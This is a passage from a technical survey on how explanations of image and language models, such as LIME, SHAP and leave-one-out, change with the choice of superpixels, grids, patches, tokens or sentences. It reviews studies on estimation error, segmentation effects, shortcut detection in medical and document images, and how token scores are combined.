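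Unlike redrawing a county, which changes nothing about its residents, redrawing a partition changes the inputs on which the model is run. In the four-feature model, an analyst with the units {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} observes the output for four inputs: nothing, *a* with *b*, *c* with *d*, and everything. An analyst with {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*} also observes four, but the two sets share only "nothing" and "everything". Similarly, with 49 squares and 49 superpixels, the images given to the model usually differ, apart from the blank image and the complete one. Some of the disagreement between their scores may therefore come from how the model responds to square or dog-shaped holes, rather than from what it relies on in the original photograph. Integrated gradients is an exception, because the path from baseline to input is the same whatever regions the analyst draws later.

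Geographers also have a natural smallest unit, the individual. Robinson compared his correlations for states and census divisions with the one for individuals, which was the right answer to a question about people. Scores for single pixels or columns are not a right answer in that sense, which scores for larger units approximate, because they too come from experiments, and those experiments can be the strangest of all. In the lender's decision tree, masking the two occupation columns separately creates one applicant who is both a doctor and a clerk, and another who is neither.

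## How finely can an input be divided before the scores become unreliable?

The scores for the small models above were exact. For a photograph, an analyst has to estimate them from a random sample of masked images, typically about 1,000, and another sample would give slightly different scores. Attributions can therefore change even when the units stay the same. This estimation error is easy to confuse with partition sensitivity because smaller units usually get noisier scores for the same number of queries (runs of the model on a masked input).

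### How many bits an attribution needs

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, calculate how small units can become before no method can score them reliably. They treat an attribution as a message sent over a noisy line. Suppose that only *k* of the *d* units affect the output, and the analyst wants to know which ones. Identifying the right set takes

$$H=\log_2\binom{d}{k}$$

bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of possibilities. Each query returns one number. If that number is the sum of the visible units' scores plus random noise, the query supplies at most

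$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\text{variance of the sum}}{\text{variance of the noise}}\right)$$

bits. Karakaya and Ercetin adapt a 1957 theorem by Jacob Wolfowitz to show what happens when the queries supply fewer bits than the answer requires. The chance of naming exactly the right units then falls towards zero as the problem grows, whatever masks the analyst chooses and however the analyst turns outputs into scores. For a given number of queries, there is therefore a critical number of units beyond which exact recovery fails.

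The table shows the requirement when five units matter. The last column is based on half a bit of information per query, the maximum when the sum and the noise have equal variance.

| Units | Possible sets of five | Bits needed | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 million | 21 | 43 |
| 200 | 2.5 billion | 31 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 trillion | 43 | 86 |

Dividing the input into twenty times as many units only about doubles the number of queries needed. At half a bit per query, 300 queries provide 150 bits, enough to pick out five units from more than two billion. If the number of important units stayed at five, the theorem would hardly limit how finely anyone could divide a photograph.

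But that number usually grows as the units shrink. If a dog fills five of 49 squares and the analyst cuts every square into four, the dog fills 20 of 196. Picking 20 units out of 196 takes about 90 bits, compared with 31 for picking five out of 196. However, the formula treats every set of squares as equally likely, while the squares that matter are often next to each other. If the analyst knew that the important region was a rectangle, there would be only 11,025 candidates on a 14-by-14 grid, and picking one would take less than 14 bits.

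The noise is a bigger difficulty. Most image classifiers always return the same output for the same input, so there may be almost no random noise to limit the information a query provides. In Karakaya and Ercetin's model, the noise also stands for interactions between units. They describe this as a worst case that gives a lower bound on how much information a query can provide. But a proof of impossibility needs an upper bound, because a method that modelled the interactions might learn more from each query. The theorem therefore holds for a noisy additive model, but is only a rough guide for a real neural network.

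### The photograph experiment

Karakaya and Ercetin tested the idea on a single photograph of an astronaut. They drew a rectangle around the face and built an artificial model that adds up the brightness inside it, plus random noise. They divided the photograph into more and more superpixels, each time estimating the scores by linear regression from 300 queries. With few superpixels, the estimates correlated well with each superpixel's true importance. The correlation fell quickly as the number of superpixels approached 150, half the number of queries, and dropped towards zero as the number of superpixels approached and passed 300.

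This model only adds up pixels, so it has no interactions for a partition to split. The collapse is therefore estimation error. It is less clear that the theorem explains the collapse, because the number of bits needed rises smoothly through 150 and 300 units.

Something does happen to a regression at those points. A regression on *d* units has *d* unknown scores, and *T* queries give it *T* equations. In the textbook case of ordinary least squares with normally distributed inputs, the total squared error of the scores is proportional to *d*/(*T* − *d* − 1). With 300 queries, this ratio is 0.2 for 50 units, 1.0 for 150 and 5.1 for 250, and it shoots up as *d* approaches 300. Beyond that, infinitely many sets of scores fit the data perfectly. Karakaya and Ercetin's text says that they used ridge regression, which limits the damage by favouring small scores but still spreads credit over all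 the units. (A figure caption says Lasso, a regression that sets most scores to exactly zero.)

A smaller experiment in the same paper separates the two explanations better. Two of its 12 units mattered, so there were 66 possible pairs, and identifying the right one required about 6 bits of information. An exhaustive search through the pairs began to succeed at about the point where the queries had supplied that much. Lasso needed more queries, and ordinary least squares needed the most.

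Karakaya and Ercetin also repeated the photograph experiment while estimating how many bits the queries supplied. Lasso's scores got worse at about the point where the bits needed exceeded the bits supplied. This is better evidence for the theorem, but they did not run an exhaustive search at that size, so the failure could still be specific to Lasso.

Scores for a real language model can be reliable even when there are more units than queries. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) used only 32 queries to score the 98 sentences of a text about Antarctica by how much each contributed to an answer from Llama-3-8B. Lasso's scores still predicted the effect of removing sentences well. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and identifying two out of 98 takes only about 12 bits of information. The predictions were less accurate when they scored single words on a different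 task. They suggest this may be because an answer depends on many words, or because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

The regression therefore probably causes most of the collapse near *d* = *T*. The theorem becomes more important when many units matter, which is common when the units are small.

### Getting more from each query

The limit also assumes that a query returns a single number. Someone with access to a model's internals can compute its gradient, which measures the output's sensitivity to every token at once and takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary query. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) use gradients to estimate the leave-one-out score of every token in a prompt. They prove that the number of model evaluations depends on the error the analyst will accept and does not grow with the number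 of tokens. The proof requires the higher-order terms in the model's response to masking to shrink quickly enough, and measurements on a small Llama model were consistent with this. But the accepted error is a fixed amount, so it can exceed the scores of small units that each contribute little.

The choice of masks also affects reliability. LIME normally hides each superpixel with a probability of one half. With 50 superpixels, about 100 of 1,000 masked images keep at least 60% of the superpixels visible. With 200 superpixels, only about three do, so nearly every query hides about half of the photograph. If the model no longer recognises anything in such images, its outputs are all close to zero and vary too little for the regression to estimate each superpixel's effect.

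Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, divided 150 photographs into 50 to 200 superpixels and found that the scores for some of them became unreliable as the number of superpixels rose. For a photograph of a hyena, the scores became increasingly uniform. This happened with 1,000 queries, at least five times the number of superpixels, so a shortage of equations in the regression was not the cause. They then varied the share of the image that stayed visible and adjusted the regression weights to compensate. With the same number of queries, the scores now picked out roughly the same part of the photograph at every number of superpixels.

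### The cost of coarse units

Treating the whole photograph as one unit would eliminate estimation error, but the score would not show where the model's evidence is. Less extreme partitions have a milder version of this problem. If a model relies on a patch of 100 pixels inside a square of 1,024 pixels, the whole square gets the credit, and more than 90% of the highlighted area is irrelevant. The patch can also be missed, as Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) found in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* when superpixels merged small identification codes with the background.

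The astronaut experiment could not measure this loss of detail. Karakaya and Ercetin averaged the true importance of the pixels within each superpixel before comparing it with the estimates, so the comparison ignored variation within each superpixel. Dividing the image into two halves could have produced a perfect correlation while showing only which half contained more of the face.

Small units also introduce an error that more queries cannot remove. When features act jointly, separate scores cannot describe the effect of removing several of them. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) measured how large this error must be. In one example, a model outputs 1 if all its features are present and 0 otherwise, so removing any feature, or any combination of features, lowers the output by 1. Each feature would therefore need a score of 1, but the scores of any two features would also have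 to add up to 1, which is impossible.

You et al. found that the smallest total error any scores can achieve over all possible removals grows exponentially with the number of features, from 5 for four features to about 185,000 for twenty. But the average error per removal falls from 0.31 to 0.18, because the number of possible removals grows even faster, from 16 to more than a million. Shapley values have a larger average error, about 0.5 with twenty features, where each feature has a Shapley value of 1/20.

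If all the features form one unit, the error is zero. You et al. prove that groups of features can also achieve zero error for any model that is a sum of products of features, but their groups may overlap. Suppose a model adds 1 to its output when *a* and *b* are both present, and another 1 when *b* and *c* are. The groups {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*} describe the model perfectly, but an input partition can put *b* in only one of them. The result is a good argument for scoring features together when they act together, but it does not guarantee that any partition will do so.

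### What repeated runs can reveal

Researchers often check an attribution by running the method again with new random masks. *Inpainting Insights* (2026), for example, reports ten runs of LIME on each of 100 images. The rankings of the ten highest-scoring superpixels had an average agreement of 0.889, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Every run on an image used the same superpixels, so this figure measures consistency between runs. A different division of the images might have given different rankings just as consistently.

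More queries improve this kind of consistency. Quadrupling the queries generally halves the random error, although Telnoff and colleagues found that runs converged more slowly on images with more segments. Garreau and Mardaoui calculate a number of queries large enough to guarantee that LIME's scores settle close to fixed values. This number grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by 128. They acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when there are many superpixels, and far fewer queries may be enough in practice.

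Even when scores are stable across runs, their values depend on the partition. In the four-feature model, one analyst's partition gives scores of 1 and 0 in every run, and the other's gives 1/2 and 1/2. Neither analyst could tell from the agreement between runs that the other had reached a different conclusion. Runs can also agree on scores that are wrong for their own partition, for instance because ridge regression shrinks the scores in every run.

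Repeated runs are still useful for comparing partitions, because they show how much disagreement to expect from chance. Suppose LIME ranks the dog's head first with 50 superpixels and a patch of lawn first with 200, using 1,000 queries each time. The change in superpixel size could cause this difference, or the finer scores could just be noisier. The analyst can repeat both calculations with new masks and add queries, especially for the finer partition, until repeated runs on each partition agree. If the two partitions still rank different regions first, random error does not explain the difference.

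## How much do explanations of image classifiers depend on the segmentation?

Software that explains image classifiers usually divides the photograph with a segmentation algorithm that the analyst may not have thought about. Several research groups have swapped one algorithm for another and compared the results. Most measured the attributions' quality scores or their consistency between runs. Few checked whether an analyst would reach a different conclusion about the model, which matters most in practice.

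### How the algorithms draw boundaries

A plain grid cuts the image into equal rectangles and ignores what the image shows.

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) starts from an even spacing and adapts it to the image. The analyst asks for *k* superpixels, and the algorithm spreads *k* centres over the image, *S* = √(*N*/*k*) pixels apart, where *N* is the number of pixels. For 49 superpixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide and high, *S* is 32, the width of the squares in the earlier example. Each pixel then joins the nearby centre with the smallest distance

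$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2m^2}$$

where *d_c* is the difference in colour and *d_s* is the distance in pixels. The algorithm moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats. The analyst also chooses *m*, the compactness. A large *m* makes position dominate, so the superpixels stay close to squares, while a small *m* lets them follow the edges of objects. Changing *m* alone therefore redraws the boundaries.

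Quickshift, the default in LIME's software, has no setting for the number of superpixels. It estimates how many pixels of similar colour lie near each pixel, and links each pixel to the nearest one that has more such neighbours. Pixels whose links lead to the same peak form a superpixel. The number of superpixels depends on the image and on the algorithm's other settings, so replacing Quickshift with SLIC usually mixes a scale effect with a zoning effect. (Some recent variants of LIME take their regions from a large pretrained segmentation model instead.)

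### Agreement with regions marked by people

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, made an early comparison using images of blood cells. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to detect malaria parasites, and it reached 96% accuracy on test images. They then chose 100 images of infected cells with a single visible sign of malaria and kept the 85 that the network classified correctly. For each image, they compared LIME's highest-scoring superpixel with the relevant area, which had been marked by hand. They again used the Jaccard index, this time calculated from the areas of the two regions.

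They tested two other algorithms. Felzenszwalb's method merges neighbouring pixels with similar colour and brightness, and can produce superpixels of very uneven size. Compact-Watershed treats the edges in the image as ridges in a landscape and floods it from chosen starting points, which gives small, evenly sized superpixels.

| Superpixel method | Average Jaccard index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
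| Quickshift, default settings | 0.523 | 0.215 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.856 | 0.183 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.888 | 0.055 |
| SLIC | 0.964 | 0.012 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.979 | 0.006 |

The settings affected the score more than the choice of algorithm did. Tuning Quickshift raised its score by 0.365, while the four tuned methods differed by at most 0.123. But Schallner and colleagues tuned every method to maximise this score, so the table shows how well each algorithm can fit the marked areas, not how well it would perform without marked areas to tune on.

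The top scores are also surprisingly high, since an automatically drawn patch rarely matches a hand-drawn outline so closely. The calculation may have counted pixels outside both regions as agreement, which would raise every score.

Even if the numbers are right, they measure how well the attributions match human judgement rather than what the network used. If the network relied on a stain at the edge of the cell, an accurate attribution would score badly. LIME can also score low when it points to the right place. If the parasite fills a quarter of the highest-scoring superpixel, the Jaccard index is only 0.25, although an analyst would still conclude that the network had found the parasite. The study therefore shows that the highlighted area depends heavily on the segmentation, but not how often the segmentation changes an analyst's conclusion.

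Schallner and colleagues do not recommend Compact-Watershed for every task, because they expect its small, even superpixels to do worse on large, irregular features. They had planned to test this kind of variation on images of stressed tobacco plants, but gave up because the classifier reached only 50% accuracy.

### The same number of segments with different boundaries

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, came closer to isolating a zoning effect. They divided each photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 squares or into SLIC superpixels grown from 49 centres, so the number of units stayed roughly the same. They combined these partitions with different attribution methods, ways of choosing masks and numbers of queries. They tested more than 300 combinations on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, using the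 networks AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

Their quality score is a variant of the deletion test. They covered each photograph in ten stages, once starting with the lowest-scored pixels and once with the highest-scored. The quality score is the network's average output in the first case minus its average output in the second, so higher is better. They used the same ten stages for both partitions, so the test's steps did not depend on the units.

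The table gives the scores, in percentage points, for LIME, SHAP (which here estimates Shapley values by regression) and RISE (which averages the output over the masked images in which a segment is visible). The squares and superpixels in the table both had softened edges, so masking faded out towards each segment's boundary.

| Partition and scoring | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, one score per segment | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
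| SLIC, one score per segment | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Squares, blended score per pixel | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, blended score per pixel | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

When each segment received one score, switching from squares to SLIC raised the quality score by 2.2 to 2.9 points. Switching between the three methods on the same segments changed it by at most 1.2 points. An analyst's time is therefore probably better spent choosing the segmentation than choosing between LIME and SHAP.

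The difference is less clear when each pixel receives a blend of nearby segments' scores. Switching from squares to SLIC then raised the quality score by only 1.0 to 1.6 points, while scores differed by up to 1.1 points between methods. Blending probably helps the squares more because it softens their misplaced boundaries.

The number of masks mattered more than either choice. When Pihlgren and Främling used 50 random masks, LIME and SHAP scored 6.8 on average, while RISE scored 16.0. LIME scored 24.1 with 400 masks and 25.8 with several thousand. The low score at 50 masks probably comes from the same regression problem as in the astronaut experiment, since LIME had about as many unknowns as queries. RISE avoids this problem because it only takes averages.

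These results are good evidence that segmentation affects the quality of explanations, but an average over 1,000 photographs can't show whether the meaning of any explanation changed. The score could rise by two points because SLIC highlights the same dog's head as the grid with a neater outline, or because it highlights a different object.

### Scanned documents and a hidden shortcut

Telnoff and colleagues provide the clearest case of a changed conclusion. They studied scanned documents, where most of the page is white and colour does little to help a superpixel algorithm find a line of text. They trained ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, which contains 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories. They used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three similar-looking categories that the network often confuses.

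Besides Quickshift and SLIC, they tried rectangles that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text, and a grid of 4 by 4 cells. They also combined text boxes with grids, keeping the boxes whole and dividing the rest of the page with grids of different sizes. The table shows most of their results. Consistency is the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same partition. High insertion scores and low deletion scores are good.

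| Units | Consistency | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one unit | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

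(The paper's text gives the plain grid's deletion score as 0.389, which doesn't match its table.)

Telnoff and colleagues argue that explanations become more stable when the units follow the structure of the document, but the number of units explains the consistency figures at least as well. The units of the plain grid don't follow the text, yet it has the highest consistency, with only 16 units. When finer grids added more units around the same text boxes, consistency fell from 0.843 to 0.615, well below SLIC. The number and shape of the units changed together, so the experiment can't show how much the shape contributed.

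Text boxes get better insertion and deletion scores, but the scores are difficult to compare. Text boxes alone leave out the background, so they do not strictly partition the input. Adding the background as one extra unit reduced the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179 and raised the deletion score from 0.031 to 0.359, even though the text boxes stayed the same. This is probably because LIME masked units with black here, and blacking out the background leaves little that resembles a document.

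The masks may also explain why Quickshift has a good deletion score but the worst insertion score. If a few black patches anywhere on the page are enough to confuse the network, its output drops quickly no matter which units the tester removes first. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports this behaviour for ResNet-50 on photographs. Masking superpixels in a random order changed the network's predictions rapidly, so the test barely distinguished LIME's ranking from a random one. Telnoff and colleagues do not give a score for a random order, so Quickshift's 0.073 is hard to interpret.

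Telnoff and colleagues' most important result concerns the identification codes that appear on many RVL-CDIP documents and reveal their category. Networks can use these codes as a shortcut instead of learning what an invoice looks like. They cite earlier work that found this reliance in 25% to 50% of predictions, and other work in which accuracy fell substantially when researchers obscured the codes.

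Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. With text boxes as units, LIME ranked the identification code first in 15 of them. When they used SLIC superpixels instead, with the same network, documents and attribution method, the code ranked in the top five in only five of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, and in one case it was 71. Explanations often show only the top few units, so an auditor using SLIC would probably have missed the shortcut in those ten documents, while one using text boxes would have seen it immediately.

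However, Telnoff and colleagues compared the partitions in only one direction. They selected documents in which the code ranked first with text boxes, then looked up its rank with SLIC. They don't report how often the code ranked highly with SLIC but not with text boxes. Selecting cases by a high rank on one partition will make the other look worse even if both are equally noisy. But SLIC's rankings were fairly consistent between runs (0.792), so noise alone is unlikely to explain a fall from first to 39th. The earlier evidence that networks use these codes also makes the text-box result more believable.

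The reason SLIC missed the codes is less certain. Telnoff and colleagues blame the merging of codes with the background, but merging alone should not hide a code, because masking a superpixel that contains the whole code removes it as completely as masking a text box does. A better explanation may be that superpixel boundaries cut through some codes. If the network can still recognise a code from half its digits, masking either half changes little, and neither superpixel scores highly. The larger number of units and the many black patches could also have hidden the effect. Masking the whole code in those ten documents, and then each part separately, would help settle this.

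### Medical images

Researchers who build medical classifiers often use a single segmentation to argue that their model relies on the right part of the image. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* divides each photograph into 50 SLIC superpixels and runs LIME with 2,000 masked versions. It uses the highlighted areas and two other kinds of heatmap to conclude that the model "focuses on the right features for diagnosis". *An Explainable Multimodal Framework for Breast Ultrasound Report Generation Using Vision-Language Transformers* uses Quickshift and 1,000 masked versions, shows the five highest-scoring superpixels, and reports that the lesion was consistently the most important region. Each LIME analysis depends on one set of boundaries, and the two papers use different algorithms to draw them, though their conclusions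 may well be correct.

There is some evidence that the choice of segmentation algorithm changes the explanation. *XAI-CLIP* (2026) applied LIME to medical images with Quickshift, SLIC and Felzenszwalb's method and obtained a different heatmap from each. It shows examples of the differences but does not measure them.

In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) provide numbers, though not for an image classifier. Their network outlines the lymph nodes and spleen in a three-dimensional CT scan so that doctors can plan radiotherapy. They estimated Shapley values for three sets of units: whole organs, evenly spaced blocks that ignore anatomy, and blocks split wherever an organ boundary crossed them. Each scan had about nine whole organs, compared with typically several hundred blocks.

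With the same network and scans, the best partition depended on the question being asked. The quality score compares the effect of removing low-ranked units first with that of removing high-ranked units first, and was rescaled to make different cases comparable. When the question was which parts of the scan supported the network's original outline, plain blocks scored 0.83, split blocks 0.81 and whole organs 0.68. When it was which parts led the network to mark tissue outside that outline, split blocks scored 0.67, whole organs 0.53 and plain blocks 0.48.

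Brioso and colleagues warn that comparing partitions by these scores is "not entirely fair". A plain block can contain part of the spleen, the organ that the network has to outline. Masking that block naturally has a large effect, but it tells a doctor little about what else the network uses. An explanation can therefore score highly and still be uninformative.

Brioso and colleagues also found that, in the attributions for wrongly marked tissue, different parts of the same organ sometimes had opposite signs, so one part encouraged the error and another discouraged it. With the whole organ as one unit, an analyst sees a single score and could conclude that the organ plays little role. A quality score would not reveal this difference. The example images come from one scan, and they tested only eight scans in total, so it is unclear how common these opposite signs are.

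In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, a study of chest X-rays and faces, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that hardly depended on the partition. They deliberately trained a network to take a shortcut when diagnosing fluid around the lungs. In 9,950 of its 10,000 training X-rays, the patient was either a woman with the condition or a man without it, so the network could learn to diagnose it by recognising the patient's sex. They trained a second network to predict sex, and a third to diagnose the condition from balanced data.

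For each network, Achara and colleagues computed heatmaps for 1,000 test images, divided them into regions, and ranked the regions by importance. They then correlated the suspect network's rankings with the sex predictor's, after removing what both shared with the balanced network. A high correlation suggests that the suspect network relies on signs of the patient's sex. They repeated this with two grids and with two sets of superpixels, one of 64 regions and one of 256.

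| Images and network | Two grids | 64 superpixels | 256 superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, ResNet-50 | 0.90 and 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.76 and 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Faces, ResNet-50 | 0.96 and 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

An auditor would have found the shortcut with any of these partitions. This agreement is surprising because the result is a correlation across zones, and such correlations varied widely when geographers regrouped the counties of Iowa.

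Several features of the method help to explain the stability. Achara and colleagues computed the heatmaps before dividing them, so new boundaries changed only the averages, as with integrated gradients. They used Grad-CAM, which takes its scores from a network's last layers. In those layers, ResNet-50 represents an image of this size as a grid of only 7 by 7 positions. Stretching that grid over the whole image gives neighbouring pixels similar scores, so moving a boundary a short distance makes little difference. They also combined the rankings of 1,000 images, and the shortcut was extremely strong.

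The table shows only whether a shortcut exists. Achara and colleagues also mapped which regions contributed most to it, but they did not measure how much those maps changed with the partition. They recommend reporting results for both coarse and fine partitions, plus an anatomical one where available.

### Vision transformers

Schallner and colleagues, Pihlgren and Främling, and Telnoff and colleagues all tested convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and treat each patch much as a language model treats a word. Results from one kind of network may not apply to the other. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ranked attribution methods on eight networks by how often the highest-scored pixel fell inside a box around the object.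 The average correlation between the rankings for different networks was only 0.35. The researchers did not vary the partition, but the low correlation is a good reason to repeat the segmentation experiments on transformers.

A vision transformer already partitions its input into patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for a photograph 224 pixels wide and high. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows that these patches are visible even in heatmaps that score every pixel separately. It compared two convolutional networks with a transformer, and only the transformer consistently produced a patchwork of small squares. The transformer converts each patch into a list of numbers before doing anything else, so the patch size limits the detail of the heatmap. Some designs also use the patches as the units of explanation. *SAP-ViT* (2026), a classifier for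 medical images, builds its prediction from contributions of individual patches, so the developer rather than the analyst chooses the units.

Aasan, Kolbjørnsen and colleagues (2024), in *A Spitting Image*, changed this built-in partition. They trained transformers on square patches, random irregular patches and superpixels, then compared heatmaps derived from the models' attention with LIME, which used its own SLIC superpixels. One test measured how far the prediction fell when they removed the highlighted areas. The attention heatmaps did better than LIME on this test when the models used superpixels, but worse when they used square or random patches.

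This is weaker support for superpixels than it looks, because each partition belonged to a different trained model. The superpixel model may have learned to use different evidence, or its evidence may have been easier to display. When Aasan and colleagues changed the patches without retraining, the model trained on squares performed poorly on irregular patches. Redrawing a transformer's internal patches therefore changes the behaviour that the analyst wants to explain.

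A vision transformer divides an image into patches, but an analyst can choose different units for the attribution. The analyst can also leave a patch out of the transformer's input instead of painting it black or grey. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that the effect of removing the units LIME ranked highest was easier to distinguish from the effect of removing random units on a transformer than on ResNet-50. This held whether the units were squares of 16 by 16 pixels or superpixels. But a transformer can leave out only whole patches. If a superpixel's edge crosses a patch, the analyst must either remove pixels outside the superpixel or keep some of the pixels inside it. Units made of whole patches avoid this problem, though they follow an object's outline less closely.

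Sampling error can still exceed the effect of the boundaries. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) estimated Shapley values for a transformer using patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which match the 49 squares in the running example. When it ran the calculation twice on the same patches, with 500 random masks each time, the two sets of highest-scored patches had a Jaccard index of only 0.211, so they shared about a third of their patches. The index was still only 0.233 when one run used 1,000 masks and the other 500.

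## Do explanations of language models depend on using tokens, words or sentences?

Language models process text as tokens. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed list, which developers usually build from the most common letter sequences in a large collection of text. Most common English words are single tokens, while rare words, names and numbers often become several. Tokens are therefore a partition built into the model, like the patches of a vision transformer. Readers think in words, phrases and sentences, so an analyst who wants a readable attribution has to choose other units or convert the token scores afterwards.

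The mismatch is greater in languages that build long words. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) gives the example of "evlerimizden" ("from our houses"), which splits into the morphemes, or smallest meaningful parts, *ev* (house), *ler* (plural), *imiz* (our) and *den* (from). Tokenizers that rely on letter frequencies often split words elsewhere. Turkish also puts negation inside the verb, as in "gelmeyecekti" ("was not going to come"), where the syllable *me* means "not". Scoring whole words therefore gives "not" its own score in English, while in Turkish the negation shares a score with the verb. The paper compares tokenizers by how well models perform with them, so their effect on attributions is still an open question.

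### "Not good" as one unit or two

Suppose another classifier gives "The film was not good" a sentiment score, which is positive for favourable reviews and negative for unfavourable ones. Only "not" and "good" affect it:

| Words left in place | Sentiment score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "good" only | +1 |
| "not" only | −0.2 |
| both | −1 |

"Good" raises the score by 1 if it is added before "not" and lowers it by 0.8 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is +0.1. "Not" lowers the score by 0.2 if it is added first and by 2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is −1.1. If "not good" is a single unit, it scores −1.

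The totals agree, as they always do when only two features interact, but the word scores can be misleading. Alone, "not" lowers the score by only 0.2 and "good" raises it by 1, yet someone who sees the word scores might conclude that this classifier treats "not" as a strongly negative word and largely ignores "good". The phrase score doesn't give this impression, but it also doesn't show that one word reverses the effect of the other.

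Words that jointly affect a prediction can also be far apart. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. The match between the two supports the model's verdict, but separate token scores cannot show this. Some methods therefore score pairs of tokens or pairs of longer passages. A token can then belong to several pairs, so the pairs do not partition the input.

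### Two ways to score a sentence

An analyst can score a whole sentence by combining the scores of its tokens or by removing the sentence and running the model again. ContextCite, the method that scored 98 sentences with 32 queries, removes whole sentences.

Leave-one-out can give a phrase different scores depending on whether we add up the scores of its words or remove the whole phrase at once. Removing "not" from "not good" changes the model's sentiment output from −1 to +1, so "not" gets a score of −2. Removing "good" changes the output from −1 to −0.2, so "good" gets −0.8. These scores add up to −2.8, but removing the whole phrase changes the output from −1 to 0, so the phrase gets a score of −1.

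The interaction terms *m(T)* explain the difference. When the analyst removes one token, every interaction that includes it disappears. Adding up the scores of the tokens in a sentence *G* therefore counts an interaction once for each of its tokens in that sentence, while removing the whole sentence counts it once:

$$\sum_{i\in G}\mathrm{LOO}_i-\mathrm{LOO}(G)=\sum_{T\cap G\neq\varnothing}m(T)\,\bigl(|T\cap G|-1\bigr)$$

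In the example, the interaction between "not" and "good" is −1.8, and adding the two words' leave-one-out scores counts it twice. Shapley values count an interaction inside a unit only once, whether the unit is scored whole or its words are scored separately and added.

The word scores can also add up to less than the sentence's score. If a sentence gives the answer to a question twice, removing either mention may change nothing, so both score zero, even though removing the whole sentence removes the answer. Repetition across sentences causes the same problem for sentence scores. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, illustrates this with a hospital note that contains two signs of an emergency. Removing one sign lowers the model's probability of an emergency only from 0.989 to 0.943, because the other is still there. If each sign has its own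 sentence, both sentences look unimportant, although removing a paragraph that contains both could change the model's decision.

Shapley values are less sensitive to the choice of partition, because a sentence's value can differ from the sum of its tokens' values only when three or more tokens interact across a sentence boundary. Such interactions are probably common in question answering, where the model must combine several words of the question with several words of a passage.

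### Adding or averaging token scores

As with pixel scores, an analyst who combines token scores has to choose between adding and averaging them. Suppose a prompt contains one long sentence and one short one:

| Sentence | Tokens | Score of each token | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 20 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Short | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The long sentence ranks first by sum and the short one by average. Both rankings are valid, since the sum estimates a sentence's total contribution and the average shows where the evidence is most concentrated. But if a report only says which sentence "mattered most", readers can't tell whether the scores were summed or averaged.

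Averages also depend on punctuation. If one token scores 2 and the other 19 tokens in its sentence score zero, the sentence averages 0.1. If a full stop turned five of those tokens, including the important one, into a separate sentence, that sentence would average 0.4. Its sum would still be 2. (This assumes that the extra full stop does not affect the model.)

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, average the token scores in each sentence. Their method, CAGE, traces influence from the prompt to the answer through the sentences the model writes in between. For each sentence the model writes, CAGE converts the scores of all earlier sentences into shares that add up to 1, then multiplies the shares along each chain of sentences. For the two sentences in the table, averaging gives the long one 25% and the short one 75%, while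 adding would give them 57% and 43%. Because CAGE multiplies the shares, the choice between averaging and adding affects every step of a long chain. CAGE also sets negative sentence scores to zero before calculating the shares, so a sentence whose negative token scores outweigh its positive ones gets a share of zero.

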